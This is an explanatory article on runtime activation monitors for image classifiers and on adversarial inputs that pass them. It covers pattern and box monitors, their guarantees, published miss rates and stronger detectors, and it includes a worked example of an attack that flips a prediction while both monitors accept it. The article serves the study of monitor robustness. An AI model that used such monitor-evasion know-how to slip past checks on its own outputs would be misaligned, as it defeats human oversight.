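# Adversarial inputs that pass neural network activation monitors

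## What does an activation monitor check, and what does it promise?

An activation monitor is a program that runs alongside a trained neural network and compares the network's internal state on each new input with a record of its states on the training data. If the new state falls outside the record, the monitor issues a warning and the surrounding system can discard the network's answer. Engineers have proposed such monitors mainly for image recognition in safety-critical machines such as self-driving cars. The monitor misses inputs that make the network answer wrongly while its internal state stays inside the record. Such inputs can occur by chance, and an attacker can also search for them.

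### The classifier and the watched layer

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into one label from a fixed list, using a series of layers made up of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces any other sum with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). The last layer has one neuron per class, and the classifier predicts the class whose neuron has the largest value.

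Such a network assigns one of its classes to every input, including inputs that belong to none of them, and its confidence does not reliably reveal those inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a classifier on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested it on 10,000 pictures of clothes. For around 4,000 of them, the network assigned a digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

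When a network is in operation, the correct answer isn't available for comparison, so any check has to be indirect. An engineer can compare a camera with other sensors, or compare successive frames. An activation monitor reads the neuron values in one hidden layer, called the watched layer, which is usually close to the output. This choice relies on an assumption stated in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) that values in the late layers are similar for inputs of the same class and differ between classes. If that holds, unfamiliar values suggest that the input is unfamiliar.

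### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An attacker can make the premise less reliable with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network misclassifies them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly, next to an altered copy that looks identical to a human and receives a different label.

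The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to an input that an attack or a proof allows. It is stated in a norm, which is a way of measuring the distance between two images. The US standards institute NIST (2025) names three norms in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This means each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small can lower accuracy even in networks trained to resist attack. Such networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82–94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 27–64% under a standard suite of attacks within this budget.

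Small changes to an input can have a large effect partly because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a single weighted sum w·x over n input values. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the sum grows by 0.9, thirty times the change in any one input. In their experiments on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, such a perturbation made one multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

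The same arithmetic can move hidden neurons far from their usual values, so a monitor might catch adversarial examples. Whether it does depends on how it separates familiar activations from unfamiliar ones, and two constructions for this have become standard.

### Recording patterns

The older construction records only which neurons are on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, run the training images through the trained network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they record the watched layer's activation pattern, a string with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. The patterns from all correctly classified images of class c form the set Z(c, 0).

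Taken alone, that set is too strict, since a harmless new image will often switch one or two neurons differently from every training image. The remedy is to enlarge the set by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two words differ. The enlarged set Z(c, γ) contains every word that lies within Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. Cheng and colleagues build it in rounds:

Z(c, γ) = Z(c, γ−1) together with every word at distance 1 from some word in Z(c, γ−1).

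Suppose the only recorded word is 001. With γ = 1, the accepted set becomes 001, 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, the size of the monitored layer in the MNIST network, one recorded word produces 821 accepted words at γ = 2. The accepted set is called the network's "comfort zone" for the class.

At runtime, the network predicts a class for a new input, and the monitor checks whether the input's pattern is in the zone for that class. If it is, the monitor accepts the prediction; otherwise it issues a warning. Cheng and colleagues store the zones as binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for sets of binary words, in which a lookup takes time proportional to the number of monitored neurons. In practice, these diagrams can handle roughly 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues propose monitoring only the neurons that most strongly influence the class score.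 The other neurons can then take any value without affecting the monitor's output.

The choice of γ is a compromise, and Cheng and colleagues make it using a validation set, labelled images kept apart from training. On a German traffic-sign data set, they built a monitor for the stop sign alone that checked a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. At γ = 0, 32.92% of validation images had an unseen pattern, although the network's error rate was only 3.27%. Raising γ to 3 reduced the share of images with an unseen pattern to 4.58%.

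### Recording ranges

On/off patterns discard how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger and colleagues keep that information and build their monitor from intervals. The construction runs class by class:

1. Run the trained network on the labelled training images and collect the watched-layer vectors of those it classifies correctly.
2. Group the vectors of each class into clusters. The method is k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres; k grows until a further cluster brings too little improvement, as measured against a threshold that the user sets.
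3. For each cluster, record the minimum and the maximum of every neuron. These intervals together form a box.
4. If the boxes prove too tight, enlarge them by moving every bound outwards.

A toy network from their paper, with two neurons in the watched layer, shows the procedure with one cluster per class. Call the classes A and B. The four training inputs of class A produce the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A spans 0.30 to 0.52 on neuron 1 and 0.45 to 0.51 on neuron 2. The five inputs of class B produce (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), which gives a box from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. Now let a new input arrive with the vector (0.03, 0.35). If the network predicts B, the vector lies in a box of the predicted class and the monitor accepts. If the network predicts A, the monitor rejects, because it consults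 only the boxes of class A. A monitor that works in this way, against the abstraction of the predicted class, is a per-class monitor. (The abstraction is the whole stored set, here the boxes and in the pattern monitor the words.)

In the example, every vector of class A has the pattern 11, and so do two of the five vectors of class B. A pattern monitor would therefore accept a typical A vector when the network predicts B, while the boxes would reject it. Boxes can miss unusual combinations of activations because they treat each neuron separately. If a class has the training vectors (0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0), one box around both also contains (0.4, 0.4), even though the two neurons were never on together in training. A pattern monitor with γ = 0 would reject that vector. Clustering helps by putting a small box around each group of training vectors and leaving out the space between groups.

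Enlarging the boxes makes a monitor accept more inputs, as increasing γ does for patterns. Henzinger and colleagues scale each box outwards from its centre by a factor also written γ. On MNIST with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was just enough to remove every rejection of a correct prediction. For the traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used coarser clusters and boxes 10% larger.

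A box for d neurons stores 2d numbers, and checking a vector takes at most two comparisons per neuron. When Henzinger and colleagues monitor several layers, each layer has its own monitor, and the system accepts a prediction only if every monitor accepts it. With four monitored layers, the box monitor processed the 10,000 MNIST test images in about 2 seconds. In the same comparison, the pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer, and it ran out of memory on the traffic-sign network's 84-neuron layer.

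### What the guarantees cover

A prediction under a monitor can end in four ways.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | normal operation | false alarm |
| Prediction wrong | miss | justified warning |

Adversarial examples that slip past a monitor are misses. The formal promises that come with the two constructions all bear on the right-hand column.

Under Proposition 1 in *Outside the Box*, the monitor accepts the network's prediction for every input used to build the monitor. This holds because each interval runs from the minimum to the maximum of the values recorded for those inputs, and enlarging it keeps those values inside. The proposition doesn't cover training images that the network misclassified, because they aren't used to build the monitor. It would also no longer hold if a user later shrank the boxes to make the monitor stricter.

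Proposition 2 also applies to inputs outside the training data, but only if the abstraction has converged. Henzinger and colleagues define this to mean that no further input of a known class would enlarge the abstraction. Under this condition, the monitor accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

No finite data set can establish convergence, because the condition covers every input of the known classes that could ever arrive. Henzinger and colleagues imitated it in their experiments by also building the boxes from the test images of the known classes, which removed the false alarms on those images, as follows from Proposition 1. More data brings an abstraction closer to convergence only by making it larger. As long as the clusters stay fixed, each added training image either leaves the boxes unchanged or widens them,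 so the number of misses on any given set of inputs can rise but cannot fall.

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that any pattern the pattern monitor reports as unseen differs from every recorded pattern in more than γ positions. The monitor tests set membership and involves no probability, which in their view makes it easier to certify than a detector that is itself a machine-learning model. The guarantee covers only the novelty of the pattern, not whether the network has made a mistake. On the traffic signs at γ = 0, only 10.13% of the images with unseen patterns were misclassified, so about nine in ten warnings were false alarms.

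To exclude misses, a monitor would have to satisfy "accepted implies correct", which is the converse of Proposition 2 and does not follow from it. A monitor that accepted everything would satisfy both propositions without catching any errors.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a vector outside the abstraction certainly does not belong to the stored set, but a vector inside it does not prove that the input belongs to the box's class. In the toy network, for example, the vector (0.04, 0.39) lies in a corner of the box for B, although no training input produced those two values together. Henzinger and colleagues accept this loss of information because it makes the method efficient, and they consider certainty about outside vectors sufficient for detecting novel inputs. For novel inputs that land inside a box, they suggest running another detector in parallel.

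The accepted set is harder to picture in the space of images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) writes it as R = {x : φ(x) ∈ B}, where φ(x) is the vector of monitored values for the input x and B is the box. Every array of pixels whose monitored values fall in B belongs to R, whether or not it resembles a training image. In a ReLU network, R breaks up into many separate pieces, and there can be more of them when more monitored neurons have intervals that cross zero.

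Some methods do produce claims about the inputs that fit an activation pattern. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules of the form "for all inputs x, if the watched layer satisfies the pattern σ, then the output satisfies the property P". Such a rule specifies a property of the network's output for accepted inputs, but not whether that output is correct. If P says that the network outputs label 1, an adversarial example could fit the pattern and receive label 1 even though the picture shows an object of another class. Ruling this out requires information about which label is right, which neither a record of activations nor a rule about outputs contains.

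### Intended uses

The gap is less surprising given the monitors' purpose. Henzinger and colleagues wanted to detect novelties, inputs from classes that the network never learned. They trained networks on some of the classes in each of four image collections, ran them on test images from all the classes, and counted how many images of unknown classes the monitor rejected. The test images were unaltered and were not chosen to defeat the monitor.

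In 2018, Cheng and colleagues similarly aimed to flag decisions without support in the training data, such as a network classifying a scooter as a car. They also expected frequent warnings to show developers that road conditions had drifted away from the training data, and they tried the method on a highway autopilot unit that selects the car in front. Their paper discusses filters against adversarial attacks as related work and explains how a pattern monitor differs from them.

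Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) arrived at boxes independently in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They wanted to prove that an Audi network, which computes a car's next waypoint, never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove this for all possible images, so they assumed that each late-layer neuron stays within its training range, for instance between −0.1 and 0.6, and proved the property under that assumption. The monitor reports when an input breaks the assumption. In this design, the proven property is guaranteed for accepted inputs, but only to the extent that a second, learned component correctly recognises which images show a right-hand bend.

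Later work has mostly kept to the original purpose. Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the yes-or-no output with a graded score, the number of neurons whose values fall outside their intervals, and evaluate it on images from other data sets. In *Hack The Box*, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) observed that research on novelty detection had not examined the security of such monitors, and they targeted the box monitor.

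## How often do wrong answers come with familiar activations?

Activation monitors miss wrong answers even without an attack. For one pattern monitor on MNIST, between 31% and 84% of the network's ordinary mistakes came with familiar activations, depending on how far the monitor's set of accepted patterns had been enlarged. In a small direct test of a box monitor, most adversarial examples also passed. Other detectors that use hidden neurons have caught most of the attacks they were tested on, so the attack alone doesn't determine whether an adversarial example passes.

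### Ordinary mistakes

Cheng and colleagues don't state what share of errors their pattern monitor catches, but it follows from figures that they give for each γ. They report how many validation images have an unseen pattern, and how many of those images the network misclassifies. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images that are both misclassified and rejected. Dividing the product by the network's error rate, 1.19% on MNIST, gives the share of errors caught. At γ = 0 this is

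(0.0766 × 0.1070) / 0.0119 ≈ 0.69.

The monitor therefore caught about 69% of the errors and missed 31%. In the table below, the second and third columns are the published figures, and the other three are calculated from them.

| γ | Images rejected | Wrong among the rejected | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 31% | 0.40% |
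| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 63% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 84% | 1.01% |

This network gets 119 of 10,000 images wrong. At γ = 0, the monitor issues 766 warnings, 82 of them justified, and misses 37 errors. At γ = 2, it issues only 60 warnings, 19 of them justified, and misses 100 errors.

Cheng and colleagues present γ = 2 as a useful setting because the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of images, and nearly a third of its warnings are for misclassified images. A rejected prediction is then about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so the activation patterns do carry information about mistakes. However, the error rate among accepted predictions is 1.01%, only slightly lower than the 1.19% for all predictions.

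The same calculation doesn't work for the traffic signs, because that monitor covers only the stop sign while the published error rate covers all 43 classes. The MNIST figures come from a single network, and Cheng and colleagues expect them to hold in operation only if new images follow the same distribution as the validation images.

### Attacks aimed at the classifier alone

An attacker breaks that condition by choosing the inputs. In a monitor-unaware attack, the attacker tries only to change the network's prediction and leaves it to chance whether the monitor accepts the resulting input.

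Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tested the box monitor in this situation in 2021. They trained a classifier on all ten MNIST digits and built one box per digit, without enlarging the boxes. They ran standard attacks from Foolbox, a public library of attack programs, on 100 MNIST images. Most of the altered images that changed the classifier's prediction also passed the monitor.

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar suggest that accepting such images might be reasonable, because they are very close to their originals and novelty detection isn't meant to remove adversarial examples. This would be a good defence of a monitor that only detected unfamiliar images. But if the network labels an altered 3 as an 8, a per-class monitor checks the activation against the box for 8, so accepting the image means accepting the wrong label. The activation must then lie within the ranges recorded for 8, either because the attack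 moved it there or because the boxes for 3 and 8 overlap.

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar then changed the boxes. The monitor rejected more of the adversarial examples when each class had two or three clusters, and accepted more of them with a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.25, which enlarges the boxes. The direction of both changes follows from the construction, but the experiment showed that both effects were large enough to show up in 100 images.

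The tolerance result is the more worrying one in practice, because Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge their MNIST boxes by a factor of 0.09 to eliminate false alarms. If the two scales are comparable, an engineer trying to avoid false alarms would choose a tolerance of roughly 0.1, and at that setting the monitor misses more attacks than in the basic test.

The test covers one classifier and one data set of small grey digits. With 100 images, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment supports "most" for this setting but not a precise rate. The attacks also did not use the monitor. When the monitor rejected an adversarial example, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar could use it as the starting point for a joint attack.

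### Activations near the wrong class

Evidence from a larger network also suggests that attacked images come to resemble the wrong class internally. Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, compared 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 altered by the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels strongly to push the prediction towards a chosen class. For each image, they collected the responses of all the hidden units in a DenseNet, a type of deep image classifier, and measured the Euclidean distance from these responses to each class's centroid, the average over that class's samples.

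The attacked images were closer to the attack's target class than to the other classes. This held when Granda and colleagues kept only the neurons most relevant to each class, and even when they narrowed these to the 20–40 that mattered for both clean and attacked images. Randomly selected neurons did not distinguish between classes or between clean and attacked images.

An attacked image can be close to its class centroid and still be rejected by a box monitor, because Euclidean distance combines the deviations of all neurons, whereas a box monitor rejects an activation as soon as one neuron leaves its interval. An image can also be far from the centroid and still be accepted, since a large box can have corners far from the centroid. Granda and colleagues also pooled the hidden layers, while a box monitor usually reads a layer near the output. They didn't run a monitor, but their measurements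 make it more plausible that attacked images would pass one.

### Detectors that recognise attacked images

The same study shows that attacked images can be detected even when they lie near the wrong class. Granda and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate clean from attacked images using the relevant neurons of the predicted class. When it used the neurons shared by clean and attacked images, its accuracy on equal numbers of both was 97–98% on MNIST and 88–96% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack and the number of neurons selected. On MNIST, the attacked digits it missed often resembled the digit the network had predicted and were difficult even for people to identify.

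Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, had earlier trained a second neural network for the same purpose. Their method, Dense-Layer-Analysis, collects the values of all the dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron of the layer before. The second network, called the alarm model, learns to tell the values produced by clean images from those produced by adversarial examples. Sperl and colleagues trained a separate alarm model for each of five attacks:

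- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take several smaller steps and keep the total change within the budget.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that carries the image across a decision boundary.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change that is small and also produces the wrong prediction.

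Sperl and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of attacks that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. When they tested each alarm model on the attack it had been trained for, it scored 0.975–0.993 on MNIST and 0.727–0.855 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the alarm models flagged an average of 22% of clean images and missed 16% of attacked ones.

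The lower scores are less impressive than they look. If half the test images are attacked, a detector that flags every image has an F1 score of 0.67. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the alarm models trained on that attack scored about 0.73. The average score across all the alarm models, most of which were trained on other attacks, was about 0.50. Sperl and colleagues hoped their method would also detect attacks not yet invented. Several of their cross-tests support this, but the Carlini–Wagner result on CIFAR-10 does not.

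They also checked whether the alarm models were only reacting to noise. Adding noise to the clean images, with the same amount of distortion as in the attacked ones, lowered the scores by at most 10%. They also trained an alarm model on the network's ordinary misclassifications, and it failed to detect them. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples produce distinctive activations that ordinary mistakes do not. It also means that a detector that catches attacks may not catch ordinary mistakes. The pattern monitor was at least somewhat useful for those.

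Both of these detectors learned from examples of attacks. In 2019, Ma, Liu and colleagues, in *NIC*, trained a detector on clean images alone, as the builders of activation monitors do. NIC, short for Neural-network Invariant Checking, performs two kinds of check:

1. The value check learns which activation values occur in each layer on clean images. It uses a one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around examples of a single kind.
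2. The provenance check learns how the active neurons in one layer lead to those in the next. Ma and colleagues approximate this by attaching a small classifier to each layer and recording which pairs of predictions occur in consecutive layers. On clean images, for instance, the features in one layer may suggest a bat and those in the next a bird, but a change from dog to bird is unlikely.

A final one-class classifier combines the results from all layers. On MNIST, the detector caught every adversarial example made with small optimised changes to the pixels, with false alarms on at most 3.8% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught more than 90% of the examples from each attack of this kind, with false alarms on about 4% of clean images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, detection rates were mostly above 90%, but 7.2% to 14.6% of clean images caused false alarms. Ma and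 colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples for each attack and network, so the individual rates are approximate.

### Why the results differ

NIC detected attacks without any examples of them, so a lack of such examples doesn't by itself explain the box monitor's weakness. NIC also uses more of the network, examining every layer and the relation between layers. Its curved boundary around the clean activations can exclude many of the unusual combinations of values that a box lets through.

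This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. None of Granda et al., Sperl et al. or Ma et al. ran a box or pattern monitor on the attacked images they used to test their own detectors. They also report different metrics, with Ma et al. giving the share of attacks detected, Granda et al. the overall accuracy, and Sperl et al. mainly the F1 score. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because any detector can catch more attacks by rejecting more images.

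The choice of layer affects which attacks are visible. Ma and colleagues found that attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, which change many pixels slightly, substantially change the activation values in the first few layers. They barely change which neurons are on in those layers, because many early neurons are on for both clean and attacked images. For most of these attacks, the value check alone worked better than the provenance check alone. Attacks that change only a few pixels, such as JSMA, leave most early values close to normal but can switch on different neurons in later layers. The provenance check was more useful for these attacks. Results were mixed for attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm.

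A monitor on a single layer can therefore miss a disturbance that would be obvious in another layer. On an early layer, a pattern monitor would probably detect little of an ℓ∞ attack, because the monitor discards the strength of each response. SafetyNet, a paper on an earlier detector, predicts that on/off patterns are more revealing in late layers.

The strength of the attack matters too, although the hardest attack to detect differs between studies. Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 was the hardest case for both Granda and colleagues and Sperl and colleagues. When Granda and colleagues repeated their test with stronger attack settings, the detection accuracy for Carlini–Wagner was 80.5–82%, with false alarms on around 14% of clean images. NIC caught nearly all the adversarial examples from the ℓ2 version of the same attack. Its detection rate for DeepFool was lower, at 91% and 93% on two CIFAR-10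 networks, which Ma and colleagues attribute to DeepFool's much smaller changes. Yet DeepFool was among the easiest attacks for the alarm models of Sperl and colleagues to detect. How hard an attack is to detect evidently depends on its settings and on the detector, so a result for one named attack doesn't reliably predict results for others.

### Newer comparisons

Since 2024, researchers have compared many more monitors under common conditions. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 methods that recognise inputs unlike the training data and work with a finished classifier without retraining it. The usual benchmark, OpenOOD, had tested such methods on unfamiliar objects and natural changes in the images, but not on adversarial examples. Lorenz and colleagues added attacks aimed only at the classifier.

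Lorenz and colleagues rate only two of the 16 methods as even partly robust and none as fully robust. Both use values from hidden layers, but so do several methods that received no such rating, so access to hidden neurons isn't enough. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the content of the images. An attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, so it has the same meaning as the training data, while these methods do best on pictures of something else. They recommend that the developers of every new method at least test it against such attacks. The result shows that good performance on unfamiliar objects is no evidence of good performance under attack, but it doesn't translate into a miss rate for boxes or patterns, because the 16 methods compute a graded score and compare it with a threshold.

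*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) gives similar evidence for inputs that nobody has attacked. The paper presents a tool for tuning and comparing 19 monitors, including the box monitor. Its main comparison uses an MNIST network and several kinds of altered or unfamiliar image. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Scores range from 0 to 100, and guessing scores 50. GradNorm had the best score on images with random noise, 89, but scored 0 on images with inverted colours. MDS scored 62 on the noisy images and 100 on the inverted ones.

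The box monitor is missing from this comparison because AUROC requires a single threshold to vary, and the box monitor has none. The tool has a separate test category for wrong predictions, made up of FGSM images. Azeem and colleagues include it because they think monitors should also detect adversarial examples, though they acknowledge that a separate line of research uses different methods for this. The rankings change so much between noise and inversion that an engineer cannot infer a monitor's performance on the FGSM images from its results on the other categories.

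These comparisons also show why tuning matters. In one experiment, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign to an MNIST network. A monitor based on Gaussian distributions detected more of the photographs than the other three, but it also raised many more false alarms, accepting only around 70% of the ordinary digits.

Published miss rates under attack are scarce for object detection, in which a network locates and labels several objects in a scene. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues expected their pattern monitor to apply directly to such networks. Unlike a classifier, however, an object detector can miss an object entirely. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring three-dimensional object detection, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection. A per-class monitor would then have no predicted class with which to select a box.

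Research on such systems has therefore looked for warning signs in the activations for the whole scene or for particular regions. *TRIM* reports that earlier work on detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, found early layers more informative than the final ones because they preserve more spatial detail. This differs from image classification, where the practice is to monitor a layer close to the output. The lidar finding concerns ordinary missed objects, not attacks.

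## Why can a misclassified input look familiar inside the network?

An activation monitor accepts a wrong answer when the values in the watched layer fall inside the abstraction of the class that the network has wrongly predicted. There are four reasons why this can happen:

- The network computes its prediction from the values that the monitor reads, so inputs that receive the prediction B tend to resemble the recorded inputs of class B.
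- A box contains combinations of values that no training image produced.
- One on/off pattern covers a whole region of values, and that region can contain more than one class.
- The layers before the watched layer give similar values to many different images, and tiny changes in many pixels can add up to a large change in one neuron.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show all four.

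### A worked example

Take an image of 200 grey pixels, in two groups of 100, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each of the two hidden neurons adds up one group, subtracts 47.8 and applies ReLU:

h1 = ReLU(sum of group 1 − 47.8)
h2 = ReLU(sum of group 2 − 47.8)

The network predicts class B if h1 + h2 is below 4, and class A otherwise. The training images produced these vectors (h1, h2) in the hidden layer, which is also the watched layer:

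- class A: (3, 2.6), (2.6, 3) and (2.1, 2.1)
- class B: (0.5, 3), (0.6, 2.8), (3, 0.5) and (2.8, 0.6)

The network classifies all seven images correctly, since h1 + h2 is at least 4.2 for class A and at most 3.5 for class B. With one box per class, A's box runs from 2.1 to 3 on both neurons, and B's runs from 0.5 to 3 on both.

A new image of class A now arrives, with every pixel at 0.5. An attacker lowers every pixel by 0.003.

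| | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each pixel | 0.5 | 0.497 |
| Sum of each group | 50 | 49.7 |
| Hidden vector | (2.2, 2.2) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| h1 + h2 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Prediction | A (correct) | B (wrong) |
| Box monitor | accepts: inside A's box | accepts: inside B's box |
| Pattern monitor | accepts: both on, seen for A | accepts: both on, seen for B |

Both monitors miss the error, although the altered image's vector is far from every vector recorded for B. It is 0.28 from the nearest A vector, (2.1, 2.1), and 1.58 from the nearest B vectors. The other two A vectors, each 1.30 away, are also closer than any B vector.

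The change to each pixel is smaller than 1/255 (about 0.0039), the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes below the precision of its input. An attacker restricted to whole grey levels could instead lower each pixel by one level. The vector would be about (1.81, 1.81), and the outcome would be the same.

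A larger change can work against the attacker. If every pixel falls by ε, both neurons have the value 2.2 − 100ε. The prediction changes to B once ε exceeds 0.002, and the vector leaves B's box once ε exceeds 0.017. The box monitor therefore misses this attack when ε is between 0.002 and 0.017 and catches it when ε is larger.

### The monitor checks the class that the network predicted

A per-class monitor is not independent of the prediction it checks. When the watched layer comes directly before the output, the network computes its class scores from the same values that the monitor reads. In the example, the network predicts B only when h1 + h2 is below 4. The recorded vectors of B all meet this condition too, because the monitor's builder keeps only correctly classified training images.

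An attack that changes the prediction to B must therefore move the vector to B's side of the boundary, where B's recorded vectors lie. The vector may still fall outside B's box. For example, the network would also classify (1.9, 0.1) as B, but the monitor would reject it because 0.1 is below B's range for the second neuron.

Granda and colleagues measured a closeness to the target class that fits this account. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found the same closeness in the last convolutional layer for the great majority of adversarial images. Many were also unusually far from the real images of their own class.

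The activations of misclassified inputs don't fully resemble those of correctly classified ones. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) computed a measure called spectral drift from the hidden activations of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Wrong predictions had significantly higher drift than correct ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. This difference is between two distributions, so individual wrong predictions may still have ordinary activations.

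*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also looks for activation patterns that separate genuine members of a class from adversarial examples aimed at that class. It uses these patterns to generate harder training examples, which resemble the target class internally, for a second network that checks the classifier. Differences between genuine and adversarial activations help a box or pattern monitor only if they push a neuron out of its recorded range or switch it to an unrecorded state.

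### The box contains combinations that training never produced

In every recorded vector of class B, one neuron is at 2.8 or more while the other is at 0.6 or less. The single box does not capture this relation, so it accepts (1.9, 1.9), where both neurons have intermediate values. Two tight boxes, one around each pair of B vectors, would cover less than 1% of the single box's area and exclude the altered image.

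The monitor's misses come from the 68% of B's box that lies below the line h1 + h2 = 4. The monitor accepts the prediction B for any image whose vector falls there, whatever the image shows. A's box lies entirely inside B's, but this overlap doesn't itself cause misses, because h1 + h2 is at least 4.2 everywhere in A's box and the network never predicts B there.

The unused space in a box grows quickly with the number of neurons. A box for 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ corners, about a trillion, and at each corner every neuron is at the lowest or highest value the box allows. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so nearly all of these combinations are far from anything a training image produced.

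Henzinger and colleagues assume that the late layers separate the classes, so a misclassified input should not be near any recorded vector of the predicted class. If the monitor accepts the input anyway, they conclude that the abstraction is too coarse, and they propose clustering as a remedy. The worked example fits this explanation, but the explanation fails if the network itself gives images of different classes nearly the same values.

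### One on/off pattern covers a whole region

All seven training vectors in the example have both neurons on, so with γ = 0 the pattern monitor stores only the word 11 for each class. It then accepts every image that switches both neurons on, whichever class the network predicts. The boundary between the classes runs through the middle of the region where both neurons are on.

The same thing can happen in larger networks. In the MNIST network of Cheng and colleagues, the monitored layer has 40 ReLU neurons, and a linear layer computes the ten class scores from them. For two classes A and B, the difference between the scores is

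score(A) − score(B) = d1·h1 + d2·h2 + … + d40·h40 + c,

where di is the difference between the weights that connect neuron i to the two scores, and c is a constant. Neurons that are off contribute nothing. A pattern determines which neurons contribute, but each of them can have any positive value.

Suppose that c = 0. If some active neurons have a positive d and others a negative d, strengthening the first group favours A and strengthening the second favours B, so either class could have the higher score with the same pattern. The pattern determines which class scores higher only if no two active neurons favour different classes. In the worked example, both neurons favour A, but c = −4, so B scores higher when the activations are weak.

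This argument is about vectors, some of which the earlier layers may be unable to produce from any image. It shows that a pattern need not determine the class, but not how often images of different classes share a pattern in practice. Enlarging the comfort zone increases the ambiguity because each added pattern admits another region of vectors. Leaving neurons unmonitored has a similar effect.

An attack usually switches some neurons on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, made with the single-step attack FGSM. The network's output changes linearly along such a line until a ReLU neuron switches, which starts a new linear region. The line crossed many of these regions, more than a line in a random direction did. A pattern monitor may not catch this, because it compares the new pattern with those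 recorded for the new prediction and has no record of the pattern before the attack.

### Many images, similar activations

The hidden layer in the example reduces 200 pixel values to two sums. An image in which half the pixels in each group are black and half are white looks very different from an even grey image, but both have group sums of 50 and therefore the same hidden vector, (2.2, 2.2). ReLU also gives other images matching hidden vectors, because it turns every sum of 47.8 or less into zero.

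Image networks reduce their inputs too. Caffenet, an early network for classifying photographs, receives 154,587 numbers per image and has 4,096 neurons in its last hidden layer. Recognition requires merging some different images, because a classifier should respond similarly to a cat whether it is on the left or right of the picture. Merging becomes a problem when the network merges images that a person would assign to different classes.

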